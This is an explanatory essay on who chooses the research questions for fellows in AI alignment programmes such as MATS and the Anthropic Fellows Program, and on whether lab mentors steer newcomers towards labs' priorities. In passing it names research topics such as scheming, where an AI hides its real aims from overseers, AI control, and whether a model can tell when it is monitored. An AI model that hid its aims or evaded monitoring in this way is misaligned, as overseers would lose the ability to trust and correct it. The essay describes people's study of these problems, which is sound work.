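# Who chooses the research questions in alignment fellowships mentored by AI lab staff

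## How the fellowships work and when a research question gets chosen

AI safety research studies how to prevent harm from capable AI systems. Alignment is the part of it concerned with whether those systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Many people enter the field through a fellowship, a paid placement of a few months in which a newcomer (the fellow) carries out a project under an experienced researcher (the mentor). Two prominent examples are MATS, run by an independent nonprofit, and the Anthropic Fellows Program, which belongs to the company that makes the Claude models.

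All mentors in Anthropic's program, and many in MATS, work for labs, meaning the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A project is lab-mentored if its main mentor works for a lab. Fellows from the two programs have written hundreds of papers, so whoever chooses their questions has some influence over what the field studies.

### MATS

MATS began in late 2021 as a trial at Stanford University, under the name ML Alignment Theory Scholars. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran it with a single mentor, Evan Hubinger, who then worked at a small nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and now leads a team at Anthropic. SERI explained at the time that participants spent six weeks, at ten hours a week, working through Hubinger's reading list. Each then chose an earlier piece of alignment writing from a set Hubinger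 had picked, and rewrote and extended it. Hubinger judged the results and decided who went on to two months of original research, for which participants chose a problem from Hubinger's own list. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $195,000 for the program.

The program has since grown much larger. MATS planned its largest cohort yet for summer 2026, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and moved to three cohorts a year that autumn. Its mentors come from AI labs, nonprofits such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Fellows usually produce a research paper. In its call for the winter 2027 cohort, MATS counted 631 alumni and more than 215 publications, and reported that 75% of alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security.

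Very little of the money comes from labs. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists about $20.9 million in cash gifts for 2025, including about $20 million from Coefficient Giving and a closely tied foundation, Good Ventures. The page lists labs only as donors of computing credits and software access: $35,000 from Anthropic in 2024, $100,000 from Google in 2025 and $120,000 from OpenAI in 2026. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, estimates that one additional fellow costs $40,800, so the three gifts together are worth about as much as six fellows cost. Gifts of this size are unlikely to give labs much influence over the research. The labs' larger contribution is their employees' time as mentors, and if labs influence which questions fellows study, they more likely do so through those mentors.

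MATS divides its work into broad research areas called tracks. In autumn 2026 it had seven: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, system security, biosecurity, and a track for people founding new organisations. Each track contains several streams, and each stream is a mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda. Applicants first choose tracks and, if they advance, choose streams. MATS compares this process to applying to PhD supervisors. Anthropic's mentors have a joint stream in MATS, so the company's staff supervise fellows in both programs.

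In the main research phase, fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks. They have traditionally submitted a research plan midway and presented their results at a symposium at the end. They can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, with further pay and mentoring. The mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work both count towards acceptance, and more than 80% of those who apply get in. MATS estimated in January 2026 that about three quarters of all fellows continue. The extension accounts for roughly 60% of the total time fellows spend in the program.

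### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic launched its program in December 2024, as Rumage recounts in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (2026). It planned a pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, who would work for six months from March 2025 and each produce a paper as first or joint first author. The company wanted to help technical people move into safety research, and it had seen outside collaborators speed up work on its own safety priorities.

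The placement now lasts four months, and Anthropic runs several cohorts a year. By June 2026 the program had expanded beyond safety to five workstreams: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. These workstreams resemble MATS's tracks. Anthropic provides funding and mentors, but fellows are not its employees. They mostly use outside tools, such as open-source models and public interfaces to commercial ones, so they cannot study some questions about a lab's unreleased models.

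More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, according to Anthropic's call for its January 2027 cohort. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% later joined the company full-time. Their output includes Petri, a tool for auditing models, and the discovery of subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. In an earlier version of the call, Anthropic reported that over 80% of the first cohort had produced papers and over 40% had joined the company. The newer figures include fellows who have had less time to publish or be hired, which may explain the drop.

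Pay and computing budgets have changed from one cohort to the next:

| Program and cohort | Length | Stipend | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 in total | $12,000 in total |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | Up to $16,000 a month for technical work, $8,000 for other work |
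| MATS, extension after winter 2027 | 6–12 months | $7,680 a month | Continued support, amount not stated |
| Anthropic Fellows, autumn 2026, per Rumage | 4 months | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month |

MATS also covers housing, meals and travel. For the economics and policy workstream starting in January 2027, Anthropic offers $4,615 a week.

### Five decisions that fix a question

In late 2026 Anthropic opened a separate residency for senior technical people. It said that "the ability to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing" increasingly matters most in AI research. In a fellowship several people share that job, and most of them have done their part before the fellow arrives. Five decisions determine the research question: who may mentor, what the mentors offer, which applicants get in, which project a fellow takes, and how the question changes once work has started.

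The choice of mentors limits which problems fellows can study, since a fellow can hardly take on a problem that nobody in the program is able or willing to supervise. MATS selects mentors from many organisations, while Anthropic uses its own staff.

Mentors then narrow the range further by proposing only a few of the many projects they could supervise. They usually propose a project through a pitch, a short description of work they would like someone to take on. The pitches open to a given fellow make up the project menu. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026) examines the public lists of projects and streams from MATS and three other fellowships, and treats each project as a bet by a senior researcher. Some streams have no such menu, because the mentor sets the direction or invites fellows to bring their own ideas.

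Admission affects the research less visibly, through the kind of person who ends up in each stream. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis of the program's admissions and alumni data. About 600 reached the last stage, where each stream ranked its own applicants, and about 120 received offers. For the empirical track, the score that decided who reached that stage weighted research skills at 50%, technical execution at 35% and soft skills at 15%. Within the research component, experience directly relevant to the streams in question counted in full, adjacent experience for 85% and distant experience for 60%. An applicant with perfect marks but a distant background would therefore lose a fifth of the total score.

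Selecting this way is reasonable when a project has to produce something within twelve weeks, but it fills streams with people who already know something about the mentors' topics and applied because those topics appealed to them. When a fellow and a mentor later agree on a project, the agreement may result as much from admissions as from their discussion.

Fellows choose a project only after mentors have pitched theirs. In Anthropic's stream at MATS, fellows get about a week to try out the pitched projects, then submit their preferences and are matched. In Anthropic's own program, too, mentors pitch and fellows choose. This is a real choice, since the projects may be very different, but fellows can have motives besides interest in the topic. More than a third of past fellows now work at Anthropic, so someone who hopes for a job there has a reason to prefer the project its staff seem most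 enthusiastic about.

The question can still change after that. MATS fellows often refine or rethink their initial idea in the early weeks, and MATS expects them to be highly autonomous by the extension. Because the extension takes up so much of the program, a fellow may gain more influence at this stage than in the original choice. But in the Anthropic stream the primary mentor remains the main decision-maker on a project's key milestones, and any MATS fellow who wants an extension needs their mentor's support. This stage is also the hardest for outsiders to observe, because a finished paper describes the final question and seldom the original one.

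In a hypothetical case, Lena wants to study whether AI agents from rival companies might secretly cooperate. She joins a stream with four mentors, all lab employees, who pitch nine projects. Five are about ways to catch a model that hides its intentions, and four are about whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it actually reached its answer. Lena tries three of the projects for a week, ranks them and gets her first choice. Nobody pressures her, and she likes the project.

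Lena chose freely among the nine projects but had little influence over the topic. No pitch dealt with cooperation between agents, so her own question was ruled out before she chose. If the stream had admitted someone else, that person would have faced the same nine projects, and the research would probably have looked much the same. Lena would have more influence if she could pitch her own project and one of the four agreed to supervise it. She might also regain some later, for instance by extending her experiments from one model to a group of them.

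### Lab plans and neglected questions

Mentors largely deciding what fellows study would be a problem only if their choices were worse than the alternatives. The usual worry is that lab-mentored projects serve the labs' plans instead of addressing neglected questions.

A lab plan is the set of research priorities that a lab has published or is known to pursue. Anthropic's program is designed to have fellows work on empirical questions "aligned with Anthropic's overall research priorities". A neglected question is one that experts rate as important and that few people work on relative to its importance. A count of researchers isn't enough to identify one, because twenty people may be far too few for one problem and more than enough for another, and a topic that nobody studies may not be worth studying.

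A question can be both part of a lab's plan and neglected, because a lab may name a problem as a priority but have only two employees to spare for it. For example, Anthropic's fellows can work on model welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral concern. If experts consider the subject important and only a handful of people study it, a fellow who takes up an Anthropic mentor's pitch on it serves the lab's plan while working on a neglected question. Conversely, a fellow who turns down every pitch and designs a project alone may pick a topic that already has plenty of researchers.

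A project that matches a lab's plan draws effort away from neglected questions only if the fellow would otherwise have worked on one. The loss is considerable if the fellow would have been the third person anywhere to work on an important problem, but there is none if the alternative was one more paper on a popular topic.

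## The main views on who should choose

Some researchers think mentors should choose what fellows study, because newcomers seldom know which questions are worth asking. Others want fellows to choose more often, because they will need that skill later. Critics of the labs make the narrower complaint that mentors who work for a lab choose questions that draw newcomers towards research the lab wants. Some people hold parts of more than one view. Few people have written specifically about fellowship rules, and most of the arguments come from career advice and from criticism of alignment research in general.

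### Mentors should choose

The case for mentors choosing the questions begins with research taste, which Chris Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, describes as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, considers it one of the most important things a researcher develops, and hard to work on directly. Slow feedback is probably part of the reason. A researcher may need months to notice that a question was poor, while coding mistakes often show up within minutes. A fellow in a twelve-week program chooses a question only about once, and so gets little practice.

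In *How I select alignment research projects*, Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and has mentored MATS fellows, describes two ways of finding a project. A researcher working top-down starts with a problem and looks for an approach that would make progress on it. One working bottom-up starts with a technique or a surprising result and works out what it might be good for while pursuing it. Perez thinks alignment researchers underrate the bottom-up approach. He has seen many newcomers read for a month, find a convincing criticism of every direction, and become discouraged.

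But he adds that a purely bottom-up approach is likely to work less well for junior researchers unless a mentor gives them a good direction or checks that theirs makes sense. On this account, the mentor supplies the reason for studying a problem, and the fellow finds out by experiment what can be done about it.

Newcomers who chose their own questions would need a substitute for the feedback Perez gets on his ideas. He may spend a day on quick experiments, then write a short document describing the problem, the motivation, a possible solution and the experiments to run. He sends it to people inside and outside Anthropic whose judgement he respects. Often the most useful comment is that the project wouldn't matter much even if it fully succeeded. Most newcomers don't know many people who could tell them that, or would take the time to.

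Perez also argues that a newcomer can't easily guard against a bad choice by working on several projects. Every project takes a fixed amount of time for reading, meetings and learning the code, and newcomers need more of it. He reckons that a first-time researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project contributes close to nothing, while one who spends 30 hours contributes about ten hours' worth. By that estimate, a newcomer who split a 40-hour week evenly between two projects would get almost nothing done on either. Fellows therefore have to commit to one project, and it makes sense to give the more experienced person a large say in choosing it.

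Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has mentored about 50 junior researchers, also thinks choosing ideas should come late in a researcher's training. He divides research into finding an idea, exploring it, testing hypotheses and writing up the results. He advises beginners to practise first on small projects of one to five days, which give quick feedback, and not to worry much yet about the quality of their ideas, because learning to have good ones takes a very long time.

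Good mentors are scarce too. *AGI safety career advice* describes alignment as "mentorship-constrained" and tells people with little research experience to prioritize finding the best possible mentor above all. If mentors' time is what limits the field, there is a case for mentors working on subjects they know well. A mentor can spot a flawed experiment in a familiar area within minutes, but may need to read for a week before giving useful advice on a fellow's unfamiliar idea.

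In 2024, employers' hiring preferences also supported this view. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, MATS staff interviewed 31 prominent people in the field and sorted researchers into three types. Connectors develop new theories and link them to experiments, iterators are strong experimenters who advance an existing agenda, and amplifiers manage and support other researchers. Safety teams at labs most wanted experienced iterators, to clear a backlog of experiments. Small safety organisations also put iterators first, while growing ones with 10 to 30 staff put amplifiers first. According to one of the MATS staff involved, many interviewees said they wanted about 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and one or two connectors.

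A fellow who carries out a mentor's well-scoped project gets practice as an iterator and ends with a paper to show employers. But these interviews are better evidence of what the field's teams want than of what the field needs. People who already have an agenda will ask for others to carry it out, and are less likely to ask for someone who might show that it is mistaken.

The mentors' judgement is also open to dispute. One reader responded to Perez's interview by calling his method a recipe for "very mediocre projects". The reader summarised the method as starting from whatever seems quick and easy and paying attention to what other people are talking about. The reader argued that such projects reliably produce publications but make almost no difference, because someone else would probably have done something similar. If that is right, a mentor who chooses this way for ten fellows gives them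 all work that would probably have been done without them.

Perez conceded that his approach is controversial and told people who dislike his research to ignore his advice on choosing projects. He argued that several promising agendas already exist and get too little work, sometimes hardly any. A team that works quickly and well can double the amount of good research on one of them. People who think the existing agendas are unpromising or already overstaffed have reason to reject the approach.

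Who should choose therefore depends largely on whether alignment is short of ideas or short of people to carry them out. If it lacks people, mentors can assign projects from their backlog and most fellows will be useful. If it lacks ideas, experienced mentors may still choose better than newcomers, but they need a better reason to pick a project than that it is next on their list.

### Fellows should choose more

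Some of the best support for this view comes from Anthropic. When it announced its residency for senior technical people, the company said that framing an agenda is becoming more important as AI models improve, presumably because models can do more and more of the execution. If so, the backlog that made iterators so attractive in 2024 may matter less, and a fellowship that mainly teaches people to carry out other people's experiments trains them for the part of the job that is becoming less valuable.

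*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, which draws on MATS's interviews, treats connectors as the hardest type to develop because they need long periods of study and debate. Iterators and amplifiers can learn more through technical experience and on the job, though iterators are also more valuable if they have enough taste to design their own follow-up experiments. If the field trains people only for today's vacancies, in a few years it could have few people who can choose which studies to run, even if it has many who can run them.

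A critic made a similar point in *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, which uses MATS's earlier name. The critic argued that because alignment researchers had not yet agreed on basic concepts and methods, those who work independently need to be unusually good at the philosophy of science and research strategy. Another reader replied that MATS's mission explicitly included placing alumni at organisations such as Redwood Research and Anthropic. The critic accepted that junior employees at large labs don't set research strategy, but said that preparing such employees was not MATS's only focus, and that independent researchers and founders have to set their own strategy. MATS replied that it already planned workshops on research strategy and originality for summer 2023, but did not want fellows to maximise originality for its own sake.

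So the right amount of choice may depend on what a fellow will do after the program. Someone who will start an organisation six months later has to choose research questions much sooner than someone joining a large team, who can leave that to others for some years.

But newcomers left to themselves often choose badly. *How (not) to choose a research project* describes a group of newcomers who did. They began by looking for the single most important problem, and their first two ideas gave them little chance to find out whether they were wrong. One idea was to develop methods for finding "true names", definitions exact enough to capture a concept completely. They planned to test the methods by seeing how well people did when using them on toy concepts such as roundness. The group later thought this feedback was so weak that it would have been very hard to stay on course towards anything useful.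 They had made the reverse of the mistake Perez warns about, putting nearly all their effort into the importance of the problem and very little into whether they could test an answer.

Both programs seem to have drawn the same lesson about experience. In August 2026 MATS announced its own residency, which lasts 6 to 24 months and promises residents research independence and ownership of their ideas. It wants experienced researchers with a substantial body of work, and one of its three tracks is for people founding new agendas or organisations. Anthropic is more cautious even with senior people. It recruits residents for their ability to judge what is worth doing, but its own staff make the first selection of problems. Residents may be professors or technical founders, on pay equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year, and they will work on "problems outlined by Anthropic researchers", matched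 to their interests and background.

That isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a physicist new to machine learning may have excellent general judgement and still not know which alignment questions someone answered last year. But it makes the residency announcement weaker support for giving newcomers a free choice, since Anthropic doesn't give one to people with decades more experience.

Supporters of more choice can answer that people develop judgement only by using it, and that a bad idea wastes little time if a mentor catches it early. The group with the "true names" project learned something from their failures that a ready-made project would not have taught them. Fellows can also choose with a mentor's help. MATS says most of its fellows work on an independent project that they scope with their mentor in the early weeks. A fellow could also write a two-page proposal of the kind Perez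 uses, have the mentor criticise it, and then take up the mentor's project after all. This would take a few days and exercise the same skill.

Perez would dispute that following someone else's direction teaches no judgement. He has seen people work with safety researchers who hold strong and controversial opinions, and come away with a detailed understanding of how those researchers think. Others worked with Perez, came to disagree with how he does research, and discovered what they wanted to do instead. An assigned project can help form a fellow's taste in these ways, provided the mentor explains why the question matters and the fellow feels free to disagree.

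Neither side has shown which method works better. A useful study would take similar fellows, some with assigned projects and some with projects they chose, and compare the quality of their research questions two or three years later. Counting papers at the end of the program would almost inevitably favour assigned projects, because mentors scope them to be finished on time.

### Lab mentors draw newcomers towards the labs' questions

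Critics of lab mentors can accept that newcomers choose research questions badly and still object that a lab employee isn't a neutral substitute. The best-known general argument of this kind is John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, believes most of the field works on problems that are easy to make progress on, whether or not solving them would help humanity survive. He calls this "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park and searches under a streetlight because he can see there.

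He explains this mainly by selection. In his example, two imaginary graduates enter the field through a program such as MATS. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it actually knows. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge their answers. He produces some small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. People who work on hard problems leave or lose their funding, so after a few years most of those who remain are like Bob, even if nobody deliberately favours easy problems.

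Wentworth then applies the idea to an imaginary lab whose head wants to win the race to build highly capable AI but also needs a safety strategy. He consults two serious thinkers. One believes that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing, while the other's position can be loosely interpreted as permitting it. The lab adopts the second position, which lets it continue racing, though both the thinker and the executive may be entirely sincere.

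Wentworth discusses only the company's official strategy, but the same reasoning applies to mentors. A lab is more likely to hire and keep safety researchers whose agendas are compatible with building increasingly capable models. Those researchers then supervise fellows and propose the projects they sincerely consider best. On this account, a lab can influence fellows' work without instructing any mentor.

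Some of Perez's remarks fit this picture. He said that working at Anthropic had helped him because colleagues with good intuitions draw a researcher towards more interesting problems, though he added that other workplaces can do the same. He also said he had become keen on adversarial robustness, which concerns whether a model keeps to its rules when users try to trick it, because labs had adopted policies that required them to solve certain safety problems before scaling up further, and this affected which problems had to come first. One of his interviewers, Henry Sleight, was then working on it under Perez in another fellowship. The example shows a lab's schedule affecting a fellow's subject, but not that the subject was a poor one, since Perez believed it also mattered for longer-term risks.

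The prospect of a job may also draw fellows toward the lab's questions. Anthropic tells applicants that fellows will investigate some of its "highest priority AI safety research questions", and many fellows later join the company. MATS tells applicants to its Anthropic stream that participants often go on to Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. When MATS asked an earlier cohort about their career interests, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI ranked highest.

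Suppose that Lena, the hypothetical fellow who wanted to study cooperation between rival companies' AI agents, could pitch her own project after all. She thinks a project from the mentors' list would give her a 40% chance of a job at the lab and her own project a 25% chance. If the job pays $300,000 a year, the difference is worth $45,000 in expected first-year pay, which is three times the stipend each fellow receives in MATS's summer 2026 cohort. Lena might therefore choose from the list even if she considers her own question clearly more important. She could do so without any pressure from the mentors, who might not even know she had another idea.

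The figures are invented, and the size of the effect depends on what fellows believe labs reward. If they think labs hire people who complete the team's projects, they have an incentive to choose from the menu. If they believe Anthropic's remarks about framing an agenda, they might improve their chances of being hired by bringing an original question, though they would still have reason to choose one that the lab's staff would find interesting.

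Fellows may also want lab jobs because of the subjects they already care about. In the MATS cohort that ranked the three labs highest, 44% of fellows worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and labs had some of the strongest teams in that area. A fellow already interested in interpretability may want to work at Anthropic because of the subject, rather than choosing the subject to get a job there. A survey taken at the end of a program can't distinguish between these two possibilities. Asking applicants about their interests and career plans before they see any pitches, and again afterwards, would help.

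A later reviewer criticised Wentworth's essay more broadly, saying that he was wrong about checkable facts, including the technical backgrounds of MATS fellows. The reviewer also argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation, since a researcher who can make progress on only one of two problems should usually work on that one. The reviewer thought the essay mostly expressed one person's preference for approaches resembling physics, but agreed that people at labs have incentives to believe alignment is easy. Another reviewer found Wentworth's account of recruitment and of avoiding hard problems insightful.

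Wentworth's essay can't settle this dispute, because he assumes that most of the field is streetlighting and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. He also allows that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. He describes a plausible mechanism but doesn't measure how strongly it operates in MATS or anywhere else.

His argument also offers little support for giving fellows more choice. Wentworth thinks newcomers turn away from the hardest problems by themselves, often within seconds of first seeing them, and then find a reason for doing so. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physicist a few years past the doctorate, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. On his theory, giving ordinary fellows a free choice would still lead to streetlighting.

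Defenders of lab mentors also dispute the critics' claim that fellows end up doing research labs would do anyway. If lab teams have a long backlog of experiments, as MATS's interviewees reported, many of those projects would wait for months or never happen without a fellow. The backlog shows that the lab gains something from the fellow's work, but it leaves open whether the fellow could have done more good on a neglected question.

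### What industry sponsorship has done in other fields

Health researchers have studied a similar problem for much longer. In 2018 Alice Fabbri and colleagues published a scoping review (a survey of the available research on a broad question) of how companies influence what scientists study. They searched three large databases for studies from any field published up to September 2017. They excluded studies that dealt only with later stages, such as methods and results, so the review separates the choice of questions from the better-known problem of biased findings.

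They found 36 articles, which the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) divides by method:

| Type of evidence | Articles | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of research topics by sponsor | 19 | Industry tends to favour questions about products, processes or activities it can sell |
| Analyses of internal company documents | 7 | Companies set agendas to support their policy positions and protect themselves from lawsuits |
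| Surveys and interviews with researchers | 10 | Industry money goes with a shift towards applied, commercial work; researchers disagree about industry's proper role |

Food companies, for example, tended to sponsor research on single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, rather than on whole diets. A separate analysis of research funded by food companies covered only Coca-Cola and a Mars research centre, because only they had disclosed enough. More than 40% of the research analysed was about physical activity, which fits earlier reporting that Coca-Cola tried to shift attention from sugary drinks to lack of exercise, a purpose that even sound studies can serve.

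The 19 comparisons are the largest part of the evidence, but each covers only one point in time. They show that sponsored researchers study different things from other researchers, but not whether money changed their plans or companies funded people who already had suitable plans. The company documents are better evidence of intent, though they come from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, whose companies had unusually strong reasons to distract people. Fabbri and colleagues concluded only that corporate interests can drive research away from the questions most relevant to public health. Lisa Bero, one of the co-authors, later went further, saying that sponsors' agendas rarely align with public health, at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023).

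*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out that studies of universities also disagree, with some finding that industry ties skew academic agendas and others finding no significant effect. Many of these studies rely on researchers' own accounts, and researchers may not notice what influences them. Studies of direct ties can also miss companies' influence on scientists they never funded. Both problems apply to fellowships. Fellows who report that they chose freely may be right that nobody pressured them but still overlook how the options they were offered affected their choice. And if fellows with other mentors copy topics that labs have made fashionable, comparing them with fellows mentored by lab staff would understate the labs' influence.

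*The 'snowball effect'* (Mitchell and McCambridge, 2021) is a smaller study that comes closer to the position of a newcomer. It started from 37 interviews with alcohol researchers, seven of whom had first taken money from the alcohol industry early in their careers, between about 1970 and 2010. Most of the seven had approached a funder themselves, often because a senior colleague had done so before them, and several said their PhD supervisor had introduced them. All seven said the funders had not interfered with their research.

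One grant still led to further grants, invitations and useful acquaintances, which Mitchell and McCambridge call a snowball effect. Five of the seven researchers accepted advisory roles with industry bodies, and five attended industry-funded events. Most had not foreseen long-term consequences, and several later suffered damage to their reputations. But all seven also won grants from governments, charities or other independent sources, and one said an early industry grant led directly to later work with an independent funder.

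These cases resemble a fellowship in that a trusted senior person makes the introduction, nobody attaches conditions, and the first contact leads to a career. But the study relies on seven people's memories, has no comparison group, and didn't measure whether their research topics changed. It makes the job-incentive argument more believable but doesn't show how large the effect is.

The sponsorship literature applies only partly to AI fellowships. Alcohol producers gain when researchers ignore the harm alcohol does, whereas lab safety mentors typically ask fellows to look for harm in models like the ones the labs sell. But labs also benefit from methods that make a product reliable enough to sell, and could suffer from research suggesting that nobody should build the next model. One would therefore expect lab mentors to be more enthusiastic about finding and fixing faults than about questions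 whose answer might be to stop building models. The health studies can't confirm this prediction.

The source of influence also differs. Sponsors in the health studies act mostly through money, and the alcohol researchers mostly reported minimal contact with their funders after an award. Labs provide very little of MATS's cash, and Anthropic pays for its own program, but in both cases the mentor takes part in the research week after week. A mentor therefore has far more opportunity than a distant funder to affect a project, including by improving it. Mentors are also researchers with convictions about safety, and many would probably pursue similar questions if they worked elsewhere.

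The comparison is therefore a good reason to check whether lab-mentored projects tend to favour the labs' interests, even when everyone involved is honest and nobody feels pressured. But it doesn't justify assuming that any bias is as large or as harmful as in tobacco or sugar research.

### Factual questions that divide the views

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk a newcomer should take with a first project, but much of the rest is about facts that people could check.

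The argument for giving fellows more choice depends partly on how much they already have. It is somewhat less urgent if they can already pitch a project and find a mentor willing to supervise it. It is stronger if the rules allow this but almost nobody does it, since fellows may then believe that choosing a listed project is safer.

If nearly all of the most successful past projects began as mentors' ideas, that supports leaving the choice to mentors. But mentors' ideas would also dominate the successes if fellows had seldom tried their own. A few strong projects that fellows proposed and their mentors did not expect to succeed would be more informative than a long list of assigned ones.

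To support the complaint about labs' influence, critics would have to show that lab mentors propose different topics from mentors at nonprofits and universities. Lab mentors' proposals may well resemble their employers' plans, but mentors elsewhere could be proposing the same topics because the whole field finds them promising. Even a large difference would do little harm if other mentors covered the questions that lab employees leave out, so it also matters which important questions have no mentor.

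Finally, the case for giving fellows more choice depends on what they would do with it. If they mostly picked topics that lab mentors already offer, letting mentors choose would make little difference to the field, and getting neglected questions studied would require recruiting different mentors or different fellows. If a fair number picked important questions that no lab mentor had pitched, the field would be missing out on some of that work under the present arrangement.

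## What the selection rules let fellows decide

MATS has no single rule about who chooses a fellow's project, so how much a fellow can decide depends largely on which stream admits them. In its call for summer 2025, MATS (2025) warned applicants that mentors vary considerably in their "influence on project choices", and most streams describe their own arrangements.

MATS's general descriptions of its program have come to give fellows a larger role in choosing research directions. The advertisement for the winter 2022 cohort said that mentors would choose directions at first and that fellows were expected to develop their own later. By 2025, MATS's *Program Overview* described the direction as typically the result of collaboration between fellow and mentor, and MATS used similar wording for summer 2026. But collaboration can mean that a fellow arrives with an idea and the mentor improves it,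 or that the fellow picks a project from the mentor's list and adjusts the experiments, so the rules of individual streams show more clearly what a newcomer can expect.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's stream at MATS begins with a pitch session run by the company. Staff present projects they would like to supervise, and fellows may present their own. Fellows try projects out for about a week and submit their preferences, then the organisers assign everyone a project. According to MATS, whoever pitched the project becomes its primary mentor and has the main say at key milestones. Other supervisors can join as co-mentors, and some are as involved as the primary mentor.

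For the summer 2026 stream, MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* describes dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other safety organisations pitching projects at the session. In the autumn, MATS listed an Anthropic stream instead, and its description of the session no longer mentioned other organisations. Outside researchers may still attend, but if they don't, fellows hear fewer proposals from people who don't work for Anthropic.

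Fellows can pitch projects, but the published procedure covers only mentors' pitches. A fellow can't be the primary mentor of a project they pitch, so a member of staff has to agree to mentor it. MATS doesn't explain how a fellow would find that mentor, or whether the mentor would have to drop one of their own projects to make time.

The trial week probably matters as much in practice as the formal right to pitch. Lena could use the week to run a first experiment on cooperation between rival companies' AI agents and show it to the four mentors, but she would have little time to test the nine projects on the menu. If no mentor took up her idea, she would have to rank those nine knowing less about them than the other fellows in the stream. A cautious fellow might drop her own idea on the first day, even though the rules allow her to pitch it.

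Anthropic's own fellowship has a simpler rule. Anthropic says that mentors pitch their ideas and fellows "choose and shape" a project in close collaboration with them. The call for applications doesn't mention pitches by fellows, though a fellow might still propose something informally. The word "shape" also suggests that the pitched version is only a starting point. Someone who joins a project on detecting lies, for instance, might decide which kinds of lie to study and which models to test. Those decisions can change a paper a good deal, even if its subject stays the same.

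### Google DeepMind

Several Google DeepMind mentors who share a stream on scheming, where an AI system hides its real aims from its overseers, are the most explicit about limiting fellows' choice. On his MATS page, *David Lindner*, Lindner tells applicants that they will work on a project from a predefined list and "should not expect to work on" their own research ideas. His colleague Roland Zimmermann gives the same warning on his page, *Roland S. Zimmermann (GDM stream)*. Fellows can form teams around the proposals, and Lindner expects them to be able to suggest changes to the list.

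A newer description, MATS's *Google DeepMind*, gives more detail on the procedure. Shortly before the program, mentors circulate a list of projects, each tied to a primary mentor. Fellows read the relevant literature, question the mentors and talk to one another. They then rank their top projects and name any preferred teammates or mentors, and the organisers look for the allocation that best satisfies everyone. The description no longer contains the warning about personal research ideas, but it includes no invitation to propose any.

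The mentors list 22 example projects, such as testing whether a model can tell when someone is monitoring it, so fellows have plenty of variety within the subject. Fellows work in teams of two or three, which may be one reason for a fixed list. If three people each arrived with their own idea, at least two would have to drop theirs. The mentors also ask for people who will commit to the team's direction once it is settled.

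Mary Phuong, another DeepMind researcher, runs a stream on AI control, which aims to prevent serious harm even if a model is trying to cause it. According to MATS's *Mary Phuong*, she offers about five projects, which fellows criticise and develop before choosing one to "own". She also accepts fellows' proposals if they sound promising, but warns that she would be a less useful advisor on them. Her warning supports the argument that mentors supervise best on subjects they know well.

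In a very similar entry on MATS's autumn 2026 list, possibly for the same stream, the mentor accepts proposals that are well articulated, promising and in line with the mentor's interests. The mentor describes a hands-off style and tells fellows to treat suggestions about their work as advice, not orders. A fellow there might have little say in the question but almost complete control over the research. The reverse could be true in Anthropic's stream, where fellows can pitch anything at the start but the primary mentor has the main say at later milestones.

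Arthur Conmy, who has led applied interpretability work at DeepMind, says he will talk through project ideas with fellows. In the stream descriptions that MATS published for summer 2026, he adds that he enjoys being closely involved and finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast. He doesn't say who proposes the initial idea, but fellows can expect him to influence how it develops.

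### Neel Nanda's route

Neel Nanda also works at DeepMind, but he admits fellows through his own procedure, in which applicants choose a research problem before he accepts them. He works on interpretability, and his approach now includes simpler methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning.

For the round that began in August 2025, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and to write up what they learned. He gave them a long list of problems he wanted studied. They could ignore it, but he told them he would be more excited about work that matched his interests. He also wanted applications to teach him something new, so copying a familiar project from the list was not necessarily the safest choice.

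About 32 people then entered a paid, five-week online exploration phase. For the first three weeks they worked part-time, reading papers and trying projects of a few days each, and decided for themselves how to spend the time. For the last two weeks they worked full-time in pairs on a research sprint, a short project meant to produce a result. Nanda described the whole phase as self-driven, which suggests that the pairs chose their own topics, perhaps with his list in mind.

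The sprint largely determined who continued to the 12-week research phase. About eight people did, and they again worked in pairs to produce a paper, with a weekly 90-minute check-in. MATS (2025) announced the same stages and approximate numbers for summer 2026.

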